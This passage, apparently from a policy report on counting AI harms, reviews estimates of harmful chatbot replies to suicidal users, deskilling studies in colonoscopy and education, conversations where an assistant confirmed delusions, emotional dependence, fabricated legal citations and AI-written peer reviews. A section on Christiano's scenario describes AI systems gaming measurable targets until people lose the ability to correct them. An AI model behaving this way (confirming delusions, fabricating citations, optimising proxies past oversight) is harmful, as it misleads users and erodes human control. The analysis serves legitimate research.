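They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that, like similar ones, favours dramatic events. It had two matching reports for 2024, both about suicides, and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 concerned individual people, three described safety tests, and three were about larger patterns. One of the reports on larger patterns was based on OpenAI's own statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Another was based on an assessment, covering several platforms, of chatbot characters that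 seemed designed to promote suicide, self-harm and other harms. Because one report can represent many cases, the total for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Those two reports account for the apparent increase from two cases in 2024.

The OECD's database contained 85 matches over the two years. Once the researchers had removed duplicates and general reports, only four individual cases remained.

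They then built an estimate from other sources in three steps.

1. **Users.** They took ChatGPT's worldwide weekly users, assumed that 18% were in the United States, and scaled the result up to include other chatbots. This gave 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million by December 2025.
2. **Conversations about suicide or self-harm.** They assumed that 0.15% of those users had such a conversation each week. This came to about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
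3. **Harmful or inadequate replies.** From OpenAI's test results, they estimated that replies were undesired in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

The result was about 2.4 million conversations with harmful or inadequate replies in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Exposure tripled, but the share of conversations that went wrong fell from 60% to about 33%. Mengesha and colleagues therefore classify the harm as "mitigating", their term for when more people are exposed but each use is less harmful, even though the total rose by two-thirds.

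On these assumptions, there were slightly fewer bad conversations a week in December 2025 than in January 2024, even though chatbots had seven times as many users. In January 2024, 0.15% of 34 million users is 51,000 conversations a week, and 60% of those is about 31,000 bad ones. The same calculation for December 2025 gives about 365,000 conversations, but 8% of those is only about 29,000. The annual totals don't show this drop because the higher total for 2025 comes mostly from the months before August.

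Mengesha and colleagues assumed that replies improved across the country by applying OpenAI's test results to everyone's conversations, without observing the change directly. Their finding that harm per use fell from 60% to 33% follows from that assumption. If GPT-5 did better on the tests than with real users, the true improvement was smaller.

The tests may also overstate the number of bad replies. OpenAI graded its models on conversations it described as challenging, and a chatbot presumably does better when someone says plainly that they need help. But older models tended to get worse as a conversation went on, and several of the lawsuits concern people who talked to ChatGPT for months.

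The estimate that exposure tripled also assumes that the 0.15% rate OpenAI measured in 2025 applied to every week from January 2024. The estimated number of conversations therefore grows only because the number of users does. If early users mostly wanted help with code, and people began confiding in chatbots later, exposure more than tripled.

The total of 243 million users is probably too high. It is about 70% of the American population, but Pew found in 2026 that only half of adults used chatbots. The total may count people twice if they use both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The 18% share also looks doubtful, because the figures in the plaintiffs' memorandum, 67.7 million out of 700 million, imply a share of just under 10%. Using that share would cut the estimates to about 1.3 million bad conversations in 2024 and 2.2 million in 2025. It would not change the trend, provided the share was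 the same in both years.

Finally, the estimate assumes that people use other chatbots as they use ChatGPT, and that those chatbots reply in the same way. This matters most for services like Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers and designed to be especially engaging. An improvement in ChatGPT could hide a worsening problem among a smaller group of people using other chatbots.

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge much of this uncertainty. When they allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in each estimate of harm and 1.5 in each estimate of exposure, they found a 59% chance that the trend was "mitigating", a 32% chance that it was too uncertain to classify, and a 10% chance that harm per use was rising. The error margins are themselves rough judgements. Still, the exercise shows that a few company disclosures can provide a usable order of magnitude where only a handful of cases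 are known. It gives no death toll, because nobody knows how often a bad reply leads to a death.

### Sixteen laws

Legislators have not waited for a death toll. JCOTS counts about 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, of which 16 had become law by the end of July. New York and California had passed the first such laws in 2025. Several states copied California's, and the bills share many provisions:

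- regular reminders that the chatbot is not human;
- a procedure for detecting suicidal users and referring them to a crisis line;
- a ban on chatbots posing as licensed professionals;
- reports to the state on safety and harmful incidents;
- stricter rules for minors, including limits on sexual content and manipulative design.

The study finds little evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population. It recommends legislation anyway, partly because new laws could require companies to provide the missing data. This also counts against the strong version of premise 1. The cases of a few named teenagers seem to have done more to bring about these laws than any statistic, though experiments give little support to the idea that people generally care more about identifiable victims.

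The provisions mostly address the most acute harms. The person in Li and colleagues' example, who keeps asking an assistant about a disagreement, never mentions suicide, so the crisis procedure does not apply. California requires a reminder every three hours to take a break, but only for minors, and ten minutes of reassurance every evening would never trigger it. The student who can no longer draft an essay would be no better protected, and neither person would appear in a report on crisis referrals.

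The reports could still improve the evidence on acute harm. Starting in July 2027, California's law requires companies that run companion chatbots to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number will be hard to interpret alone, because it can rise when more users are in danger or when a company gets better at noticing them. The law also exempts some products, and critics cited by JCOTS say similar exemptions elsewhere may leave mainstream chatbots uncovered.

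Congress had passed no chatbot law by the time of the Virginia study. One federal bill, the SAFE BOTs Act, would require a four-year study of how chatbots affect the mental health of minors. Following the same young people for four years could reveal gradual changes that would not appear in incident reports. But the bill would block states from passing their own laws on the matters it covers.

A Virginia bill, SB 796, came closest to addressing both kinds of harm. It would have required large chatbot operators to tell the state's attorney general within 15 days of learning of a death, suicide attempt, severe injury or psychiatric emergency linked to their product. That could have produced something like an official register, though one based on companies' reports about themselves. Legislators referred the bill for study in 2026 instead of passing it.

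SB 796 would also have required operators to identify users who were becoming emotionally dependent and to reduce the risk to them. Each company would have needed a rule for deciding which users were dependent. OpenAI must already have a similar rule to produce its 0.15% figure for emotional attachment. A regulator could compare companies only if they all used the same rule.

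## Eroded judgment and dependence: what would count as a case

Someone investigating a suicide starts with a recorded death. No equivalent of a death certificate exists for a student who can no longer draft an essay without an AI assistant, and she may not have noticed the problem herself. Before officials could count people like her, someone would have to define what she has lost.

### A rule for lost skill

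A simple case definition might be *a person who could once do a task to a set standard without AI, has since used AI for it, and can no longer reach that standard alone*. Applying it requires testing people before and after they use AI, and hardly anyone has taken the earlier test. A student who began using an assistant in her first term may never have been able to draft a decent essay, in which case she would not meet the definition. To include her, a researcher would have to estimate how well she would write by now if she had practised alone.

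The rule would also count people who have lost nothing they need. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting satellite navigation. The gastroenterologist Rajiv Bhuta told The Hospitalist that machines have deskilled people in thousands of small ways, mostly to society's benefit, but that no earlier machine could do this to attention, creativity and reason.

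A better rule would also require that the person still need the skill, because the AI sometimes fails or because somebody has to check its work. Under this rule, a pharmacist who can no longer work out a child's dose without software is a case if the software sometimes gets doses wrong. If the next version never gets one wrong and never goes offline, she stops being a case without having relearned anything. A count of cases would therefore partly measure how reliable the software is.

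### Colonoscopies without the software

Medicine has an unusually clear before-and-after test. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals already score doctors by their *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues used this rate to study four Polish centres that had introduced AI software that points out growths on the screen.

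*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises the results. The 19 doctors had 28 years of experience on average. In the three months before the software arrived, they performed 795 colonoscopies and found an adenoma in 28.4% of them. In the three months after, they performed 648 without its help, and the rate fell to 22.4%. The 95% interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

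The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors to work with or without the software, so something else may have changed between the periods. The patients differed somewhat, and Zhou notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might miss more growths. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. A doctor used to seeing a box around each growth may look less carefully when there is no box.

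*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI software. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using the software and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this improvement almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor performed each examination. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

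This trial was not randomised either, and some of the less experienced doctors performed few colonoscopies in the last phase. Still, both studies may be right. Budzyń and colleagues measured the Polish doctors' unaided work during months when those doctors were using AI on other patients, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after the software is removed. If so, a case definition would have to specify how long a person should go without AI before the test.

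There is little other evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence about doctors' skill without AI in only one study, the Polish one. The review does not include the Norwegian trial. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but it included only six doctors.

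Colonoscopy is also unusual because researchers can link a doctor's detection rate to disease. In 2014 Douglas Corley and colleagues studied more than 300,000 colonoscopies and found that each extra percentage point in that rate went with a 3% lower risk of the patient later developing bowel cancer. If the Polish fall of six points lasted, and the same relationship held, the risk would rise by about a fifth. That is probably too pessimistic, because the Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so the growths they missed may have been mostly less dangerous. Also, in a large set of randomised trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. A hospital that always uses the software could therefore find more growths even if its doctors got worse at working alone.

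### Learning with and without AI

Unlike the doctors, who already had the skill in question, students are still learning theirs, and researchers can randomly assign them to learn with or without AI. This gives better evidence of cause and effect.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 mathematics pupils. It took place at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot interface to GPT-4, some with a version instructed to protect learning, and some without AI. Pupils with the ordinary version did 48% better than those without AI during practice, but 17% worse in the exam that followed, when nobody had AI. The protective version largely removed the harm.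 Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who had used AI were too optimistic about their learning. A survey asking pupils whether AI had weakened their mathematics would therefore probably miss the loss.

The effect can appear quickly. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, some adults had GPT-5 in a sidebar while they worked through 12 fraction problems, and others did not. Everyone then did three more problems without it. Those who had used the sidebar version solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for the others.

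But the researchers had excluded people who got fewer than three practice problems right, and someone who could not do fractions could pass that check by asking GPT-5. The AI group therefore probably kept more weak participants. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a test of ability beforehand, the gap shrank from 17 points to six, with the AI group getting 71% right and the other group 77%. Participants' pay did not depend on their answers, so some of the remaining gap may reflect reduced effort more than reduced ability. In the first experiment, people who had lost the assistant also skipped more problems. They skipped more in the repeat too, but the difference was smaller and could have been chance.

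Other trials have had conflicting results on whether AI harms learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. The later gain narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the earlier gain may come from cheating, because students in the AI group broke the rules more often during the first test, whereas nobody broke them during the second. Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 other studies and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, though many experiments in this field test specially designed tutors.

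The longest delay before a test was 45 days, in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*. Barcaui assigned 120 Brazilian business students to prepare a presentation on AI with or without ChatGPT, then gave them a surprise test. The ChatGPT group answered 57.5% of the questions correctly, and the other group 68.5%. Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, and nobody checked whether those assigned to work without ChatGPT had done so. Each student had also prepared only one topic, while the test covered all of them, so many questions concerned material the student had not researched.

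Part of the disagreement may come from how people use AI. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, most of the AI users asked for explanations, and their gains lasted. The few who had it write the essay for them handed in better work that day but had lost the advantage a week later. In Liu and colleagues' AI group, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which sorts such trials by design, finds this pattern repeatedly.

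However, people chose how to use the AI, so the comparison is no longer randomized. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 37 people had the assistant but reported not using it, and they solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for people who never had it. Perhaps people who ignore an assistant are more determined to begin with. Hours of AI use would also be a poor measure of exposure for counting cases, since an hour of explanations may have the opposite effect to an hour of ready-made answers.

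In the best-known study of this subject, from 2025, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the electrical activity of 54 volunteers' brains as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions. Some months later, 18 of the volunteers returned for another session. Nine of them had previously used ChatGPT and now wrote without it, and their connections were still comparatively weak. Nine people are far too few for a firm conclusion, and a published comment by Stankovic and colleagues also criticised the analysis of the recordings and inconsistencies in the reported results. Weaker connections could reflect less effort, and they are not a measure of how well somebody writes.

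| People | Use of AI | When they worked without it | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish mathematics pupils | Four sessions | In the exam after practice | 17% lower marks with an ordinary chatbot |
| American adults doing fractions (second experiment) | One short session | Immediately | 71% correct, against 77% |
| American undergraduates | Up to 35 minutes | Immediately and a week later | 7.2 points higher, then 3.9 points higher |
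| Brazilian undergraduates | Two weeks | 45 days later | 57.5% correct, against 68.5% |
| Polish doctors | Up to three months | While still using AI on other patients | Detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Norwegian doctors | Months | In the months after giving it up | No significant change |

None of the experiments on students lasted nearly as long as the three years that the student in the example has used her assistant. A small loss in each session might add up over that time, or she might recover within a term of writing without it.

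### Judgment in 1.5 million conversations

Many personal decisions, unlike fraction problems, have no right answer. If a woman leaves her husband after a chatbot calls him a narcissist, an outsider can't easily tell whether the chatbot misled her or helped her see clearly. Sharma and colleagues try to define the harm without deciding which choice was correct. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

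A transcript seldom shows what somebody truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, meaning that a conversation could distort a person's beliefs, judgments or actions, whether or not it did. They compare this to a doctor who could override a patient's wishes by controlling access to medicines, but may never do so. They count harm as *actualised* when the conversation contains signs that it has happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that the AI wrote.

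Sharma and colleagues applied these definitions to 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on written scales from "none" to "severe". On the scale for beliefs, a conversation is mild if the AI lets a minor factual error pass, and severe if it confirms a delusion about a government plot.

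The model flagged severe potential to distort reality in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample, and actualised distortion of reality in 0.048%, or about 720. In some of the actualised cases, users had come to believe in conspiracies and then ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. The model flagged actualised distortion of actions in 0.018% of conversations, often where users regretted sending messages the AI had drafted. It flagged no actualised distortion of value judgments.

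The model checked conversations with moderate potential, as well as severe ones, for signs of actual harm, so 0.048 is not a share of 0.076. Dividing the two figures therefore does not show that nearly two-thirds of the severe conversations did harm.

The researchers consider their figures for actual harm a likely lower bound because they could see harm only if it showed in the same conversation. A person who regrets a message the next day may never tell the chatbot, and a person who still holds a false belief would have no regret to express. But false alarms could make the figures too high. For a harm this rare, wrongly flagging one harmless conversation in 2,000 would by itself produce a rate of about 0.05%. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of the human's. This suggests that large errors are uncommon, but the check counts rating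 a "moderate" conversation "severe" as a success. The researchers warn against reading the rates as precise.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share of thumbs up was higher than average in conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and in those where users had adopted false beliefs. It was below average only where users' judgments or actions had gone wrong in ways they often recognised and regretted. Complaints might therefore reveal some regretted actions, such as sending a bad message to a former partner, but hardly any false beliefs, because people whom an assistant has persuaded of a conspiracy theory probably think it helped them.

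In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. New models could be the cause, but so could a change in who rates conversations or a growing willingness to confide in a chatbot. The gradual improvement in overdose certificates created a similar ambiguity.

This is probably the closest anyone has come to a case definition for eroded judgment, and the researchers published their scales and instructions so that other companies can use them. But each conversation is a separate case, so one person who returns every evening could account for dozens. The person in Li and colleagues' example, who slowly comes to distrust others over many considerate exchanges, might have no conversation rated worse than "mild".

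### Dependence and useful reliance

Sharma and colleagues' scales also cover dependence. Reliance is moderate if a person has difficulty functioning without AI and severe if they cannot function without it. In some conversations, users asked the assistant what to do before doing almost anything, with questions such as "should I shower or eat first".

This definition sensibly ignores hours of use, because a programmer who works with an assistant all day and doesn't mind when it goes offline isn't dependent, while someone who uses it for half an hour and panics without it may be. But the definition would also include a blind man who relies on a chatbot to read his mail. He has trouble managing without it, as many people would without their glasses, but it makes him better off. Sharma and colleagues accordingly treat reliance as something that can make harm more likely, not as a harm in itself.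 OpenAI's figure for emotional attachment has the same limitation.

In 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues ran a four-week randomised study of 981 adults to find out whether chatbots cause harmful dependence. They asked participants to use ChatGPT every day and assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less with other people.

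That result may only reflect lonely participants talking for longer, because the researchers did not assign how long people talked. The features they did assign had smaller and less consistent effects. For example, people assigned personal conversations became slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended ones, but tended to be less dependent. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one for a month was better or worse than not using one. Participants also averaged only about five minutes a day, far less than the people clinicians worry about.

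Later trials have addressed some of these gaps. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues randomly varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users, in trials with 3,532 people, some of whom used it for a month. Moderately relationship-seeking versions produced the most attachment. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues had 2,302 people in Britain talk to a chatbot, and three-quarters of those who had discussed a personal problem later said they had followed its advice. As Sharma and colleagues note, neither team found a lasting benefit to well-being. Attachment without any benefit is closer to harmful dependence than attachment alone, but people can enjoy something without it raising their score on a well-being questionnaire.

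Surveys cover more people but provide weaker evidence about cause. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (404 Media, November 2026) describes a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. AI friendship could make young people lonely by taking up time they would have spent with others, or loneliness could lead them to an AI friend, which might even help. In a week-long experiment, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness.

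The same Gallup study found that about 93% of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship. If both figures describe the whole sample, then of the 33 in every hundred who had used an AI companion, at least 26 also had such a friendship, so a complete lack of human company can't explain why most of them used one. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to measure loneliness before people start using a companion and then follow them.

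### How gaming became a diagnosis

Health organizations have already had to distinguish harmful gaming from ordinary gaming. In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association listed internet gaming disorder as a condition that needed more research. WHO went further and included gaming disorder in ICD-11, the successor to the classification used for overdose deaths. Member states adopted ICD-11 in 2019, and it took effect in 2022.

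The definition requires that the person has lost control over their gaming, gives it priority over other interests and daily activities, and keeps playing, or plays more, despite harmful consequences. The pattern must also cause serious distress or damage to family life, work, education or another important part of life, normally for at least 12 months. The definition sets no limit on hours, so a professional who practises for ten hours a day does not qualify if the rest of her life is unharmed.

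Many researchers objected. In 2017 Espen Aarseth and colleagues argued that the evidence was poor, that the criteria were based too closely on those for drugs and gambling, and that experts did not agree on the symptoms. They feared that doctors would label healthy children as ill. Critics also suspected that heavy gaming was often a way of coping with depression or anxiety, so doctors who used the new diagnosis would mistake a symptom for a cause. Hans-Jürgen Rumpf and colleagues replied in 2018 that patients were already seeking treatment, and that a recognised diagnosis would help them get it and would aid research.

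Even after gaming disorder had an agreed name, there was at first no agreed estimate of how common it was. In 2021 Matthew Stevens and colleagues combined 53 surveys and estimated that 3% of people had it. When they used only the surveys with better samples, the estimate fell to 2%, with an interval from 0.2% to 17%. Much of the variation came from the choice of questionnaire. Many of the surveys predated ICD-11 and used other criteria, so later surveys may agree more closely.

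A similar definition for chatbots would cover someone who talks to a companion until four every morning, has tried to stop and has lost a job over it. It would exclude the programmer, the blind man, and the student, who gets good marks and has no wish to stop. Medical records would include only people who saw a doctor who recognised the problem, so a survey of the whole population would be a better basis for a count.

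### From a test score to a public count

The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards already has an entry on lost learning, *Study Warns of Potential Memory Weakening from ChatGPT Use in Education* (2026), based on news of Barcaui's experiment. The monitor lists the experiment as a single item, which doesn't show how many other students remember less than they would have without ChatGPT.

It would be easy to produce a more impressive number. Suppose a case is any student who scores below 6 out of 10 on Barcaui's test. About 49% of the ChatGPT group did so, compared with 26% of the others, which makes the relative risk about 1.86. If half of all students studied with ChatGPT, the formula for the attributable fraction gives:

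**0.5 × 0.86 / (1 + 0.5 × 0.86) ≈ 30%**

A newspaper could then report that AI causes 30% of low scores, even though the figure comes from one test of 85 business students and would change with a different pass mark. Contractor and Reyes' results would give a negative fraction, which would mean that AI prevents low scores.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses a larger sample, with millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. It compares problems that AI can answer more easily with those it can answer less easily, and supervised work with unsupervised work, and concludes that AI reduced both study time and learning. Without random assignment, this is weaker evidence of cause than a trial, but it covers real homework over a much longer period. The platform's customers are not a representative sample of pupils, and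 the company could change its exercises or stop sharing its data.

England's National Reference Test comes closer to the American blood lead survey. Since 2017 it has given a sample of pupils in their last year of compulsory exams largely the same English and mathematics questions each year. It could reveal a small fall in ability across a whole generation that no parent or teacher would notice. To attribute such a fall to AI, researchers would also need data on how each pupil used it and a trial lasting years to estimate its effect. That trial will become harder to run as fewer pupils go without AI.

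Much of what a public count would need already exists for colonoscopy. Norway's national registry, Gastronet, collects detection rates under a common definition, and Pedersen and colleagues drew their data from it. If Gastronet also recorded whether the software was on, officials could publish the unaided detection rate each year and watch for a decline. There is no agreed test of how well people weigh up a quarrel with a friend, which a similar register of judgment would need.

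## Degraded institutions: harm without an individual victim

A researcher can test a doctor or a student by having them work without AI, but nobody can test a court system, a scientific journal or the polling industry this way. These institutions can lose the ability to judge cases fairly, find mistakes in research or learn what the public thinks. Outsiders see only the output, which may look normal while that ability declines.

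Suppose a court decides 1,000 cases a year and gets 50 of them wrong. Its judges begin to rely on AI summaries of the evidence, and the number of wrong decisions rises to 60. Every losing party still gets a reasoned, signed ruling, perhaps sooner than before. Ten more people a year lose cases they should have won, but nobody can say which ten. Modellers of drug resistance can't say which deaths it caused either, but they know roughly how many patients died. Nobody has a total for wrong rulings, because counting them would require a more reliable court to retry the cases.

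The harm also reaches people who never go to court. A landlord may keep a deposit because he expects a careless judge to side with him, and the tenant may give up for the same reason.

### Institutions that need fewer people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect this kind of decline. People influence institutions openly by voting or choosing what to buy, but institutions also serve people partly because they need them to operate. A government needs taxpayers, clerks, judges and soldiers, any of whom can object, resign or refuse. If AI does their work more cheaply, competition pushes institutions to replace them. People then lose the influence they had from being needed, even if they keep all their legal rights.

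In a hypothetical benefits office with 400 clerks, a new rule wrongly cuts off people whose illness comes and goes. Within weeks, some clerks are bending the rule, others are complaining to managers, and one has called a newspaper. Software in the clerks' place would apply the rule to every file on the first afternoon, and the office's usual figures, such as cost per claim and days to a decision, would improve.

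If this argument is right, services could get faster and cheaper while policy responds less and less to what people want. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that they have no external reference point for measuring such a loss, and suggest tracking indirect signs, such as AI's share of the economy.

In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared the answers to 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, with what the US government later did. After accounting for the wishes of rich people and interest groups, they found that average citizens had almost no influence on policy. Critics replied that rich and average Americans agree on most questions, which makes their influence hard to separate. Researchers therefore disagree about how responsive the government was to citizens long before chatbots, which is the baseline for measuring any harm from AI.

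### Targets that keep improving

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes another route to the same result. Trial and error works well on goals that are easy to measure over a short period. A police force, for example, can measure reported crimes more easily than the crime it prevents. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between progress on easily measured goals and progress on other goals, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep whichever ones improve the measurement.

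Software could test 1,000 small changes to how a city's police work and keep every change that lowers reported crime. Better street lighting might pass the test, but a longer reporting form might also pass because it makes some victims give up on reporting. The software couldn't distinguish the two unless somebody gave it another measure.

Christiano thinks people will correct such problems for a while by choosing better measures. Eventually the systems may become too complex for anyone to correct without help, and there may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People may be getting richer, and the damage may look much like ordinary corporate lobbying.

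One possible sign of this harm is a target that improves while an independent measure of the same goal does not. The United States already has an independent measure of crime, the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks a sample of people whether they have been victims, including of crimes they never reported. If reported burglaries fell by a third and the survey showed no change, the police would probably have reduced reporting rather than burglary. Feelings of safety are another measure, and Harvard Kennedy School Government Performance Lab's *Beyond Crime Stats* (2025) points out that counts of shootings and arrests reveal little about them. But in Christiano's scenario, a system could also learn to create a false sense of security.

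People gamed such targets long before AI. Under CompStat, a management system that New York's police introduced in 1994, commanders had to answer for their crime figures, and some officers recorded serious crimes as minor ones. In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, Clarke (2020) notes that people who tamper with measurements this way tend to get caught, as they eventually were with CompStat, but worries that machine-learning systems will be harder to catch because their workings are harder to interpret. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that such systems are easier to inspect than human brains, so replacing individual officers with them shouldn't make much difference, though replacing a whole department might.

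### Would people notice in time?

One objection to both arguments is that people usually notice when a measure stops serving them. When the mathematician George Dantzig used an early computer to plan his diet, it recommended 500 gallons of vinegar, so he removed vinegar from the list of foods and tried again. He could do this because the answer was obviously absurd and he didn't have to follow it. The objection doesn't hold for a tenant who can't see that her judge read a misleading summary.

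Jedlička's objection that such scenarios leave out opposition applies here too. The clerks might strike, or voters might elect a party that promises human decisions. The objection seems fair against any forecast that treats the decline as inevitable. It is less reassuring when nobody has detected the decline, since people seldom organise against something they don't know about.

Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, replied to Christiano that a long period of quiet decline would be unstable. He argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and undo the damage, while people who had lost the power to do that would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano agreed that the period might be brief. If so, even good yearly statistics might come too late to help.

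### Citations to cases that don't exist

Some traces of AI in institutions are easy to count. On 15 December 2025, California's Public Employment Relations Board warned a self-represented litigant who had relied on three fabricated precedents. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, includes the decision in his database of legal decisions about AI-fabricated material, usually citations. The legal software company Vaquill reports that the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

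A fabricated citation resembles a signature disease, one that almost always has the same cause. Lawyers have always made mistakes with citations, but before chatbots they rarely cited a nonexistent case complete with parties, date and quotations. A judge can also confirm the fabrication in minutes by looking up the case.

But a fabricated citation reveals only one kind of error. An AI-drafted brief may cite only real cases and leave out the one that would have won the dispute. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that specialised legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Their definition of hallucination included answers that cite a real case for something it does not support, and checking that the case exists won't catch those errors.

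Judges' own work has the same problem. In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings that contained glaring errors, such as false quotations. They later told a senator that members of their staff had used AI to help draft the rulings. Lawyers had noticed the errors by comparing the rulings with the record. If AI had only led a judge to give one witness slightly too little weight, that comparison would not have revealed the error.

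The database has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025, with about 90% of those decisions dating from that year. *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gives 1,545 for 4 June. By October the total had tripled in under ten months, though it is cumulative and can only rise. Charlotin added about 5.3 cases a day between December and June, and 5.0 a day between June and October. In 2025 courts had issued fewer than two a day. The pace rose sharply and then levelled off, although some of the 2026 additions may be older decisions that he found late.

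Three things determine how many cases get into the database:

**recorded cases = filings drafted with AI × share with a fabricated citation × share of those that a court catches and writes about**

Suppose people use AI to draft 100,000 filings in one year, 1% contain a fabricated citation, and courts catch 10% of those. The database gains 100 cases. The next year people draft 200,000, better software halves the error rate, and judges who now expect the problem catch 30%. The database gains 300 cases, although there were 1,000 faulty filings in each year.

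None of the three numbers is known for real courts. beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* quotes Charlotin's warning that the database doesn't track the "necessarily wider" universe of fake citations. An analysis published by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, left out a case in which judges had questioned a lawyer about hallucinations at a hearing, because the court had not yet issued a written opinion. New rules could also reduce fabrications while leading judges to check for them more often. For example, UNC Law Library mentions one state's requirement that filers verify that the authorities they cite exist.

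A random audit would avoid most of these problems. A court system could draw 1,000 filings from each year since 2019 and check every citation. Courts keep their filings, so an auditor could still measure the baseline from before lawyers used AI, which a researcher studying students' writing can't do. The audit would estimate the rate of fabricated citations, including those nobody caught at the time, but not the rate of bad rulings.

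The recorded cases also do some direct harm, because judges have to spend time on them. Some judges complained to Bloomberg Government that the problem distracts from the merits of cases. Courts could count the hours lost, but none is known to have done so.

### Reviews that nobody wrote

Before a journal or conference accepts a paper, it asks other researchers to review it for mistakes. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated that AI had written or substantially altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in these reviews at four AI conferences. They measured how often certain words appeared in reviews known to be written by people and in reviews they had generated with AI, then calculated which mixture of the two best matched the conference reviews. They did not try to identify which individual reviews contained AI text.

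In November 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells detection software, classified 21% of nearly 76,000 reviews for another conference, ICLR 2026, as entirely AI-generated. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Liang and colleagues estimated a share of text and Pangram counted whole reviews. Unlike the court database, both methods cover all the reviews, not only those that someone complained about. Researchers can also test both methods for false alarms on reviews from before ChatGPT.

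An AI-written review may still be a good one. Giuseppe Russo Latona and colleagues found that AI-assisted reviews for ICLR 2024 tended to give higher scores, and that a borderline paper with at least one such review was 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted. This is evidence that AI changed decisions, but we can't tell whether it made them worse, because nobody has a list of the papers that deserved acceptance.

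In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, measured the reliability of their peer review by sending 882 papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 23% of them. If a future experiment found disagreement on 35%, something would clearly have gone wrong. But a fall to 10% would be hard to interpret, because the committees might be judging better or might both be relying on the same chatbot.

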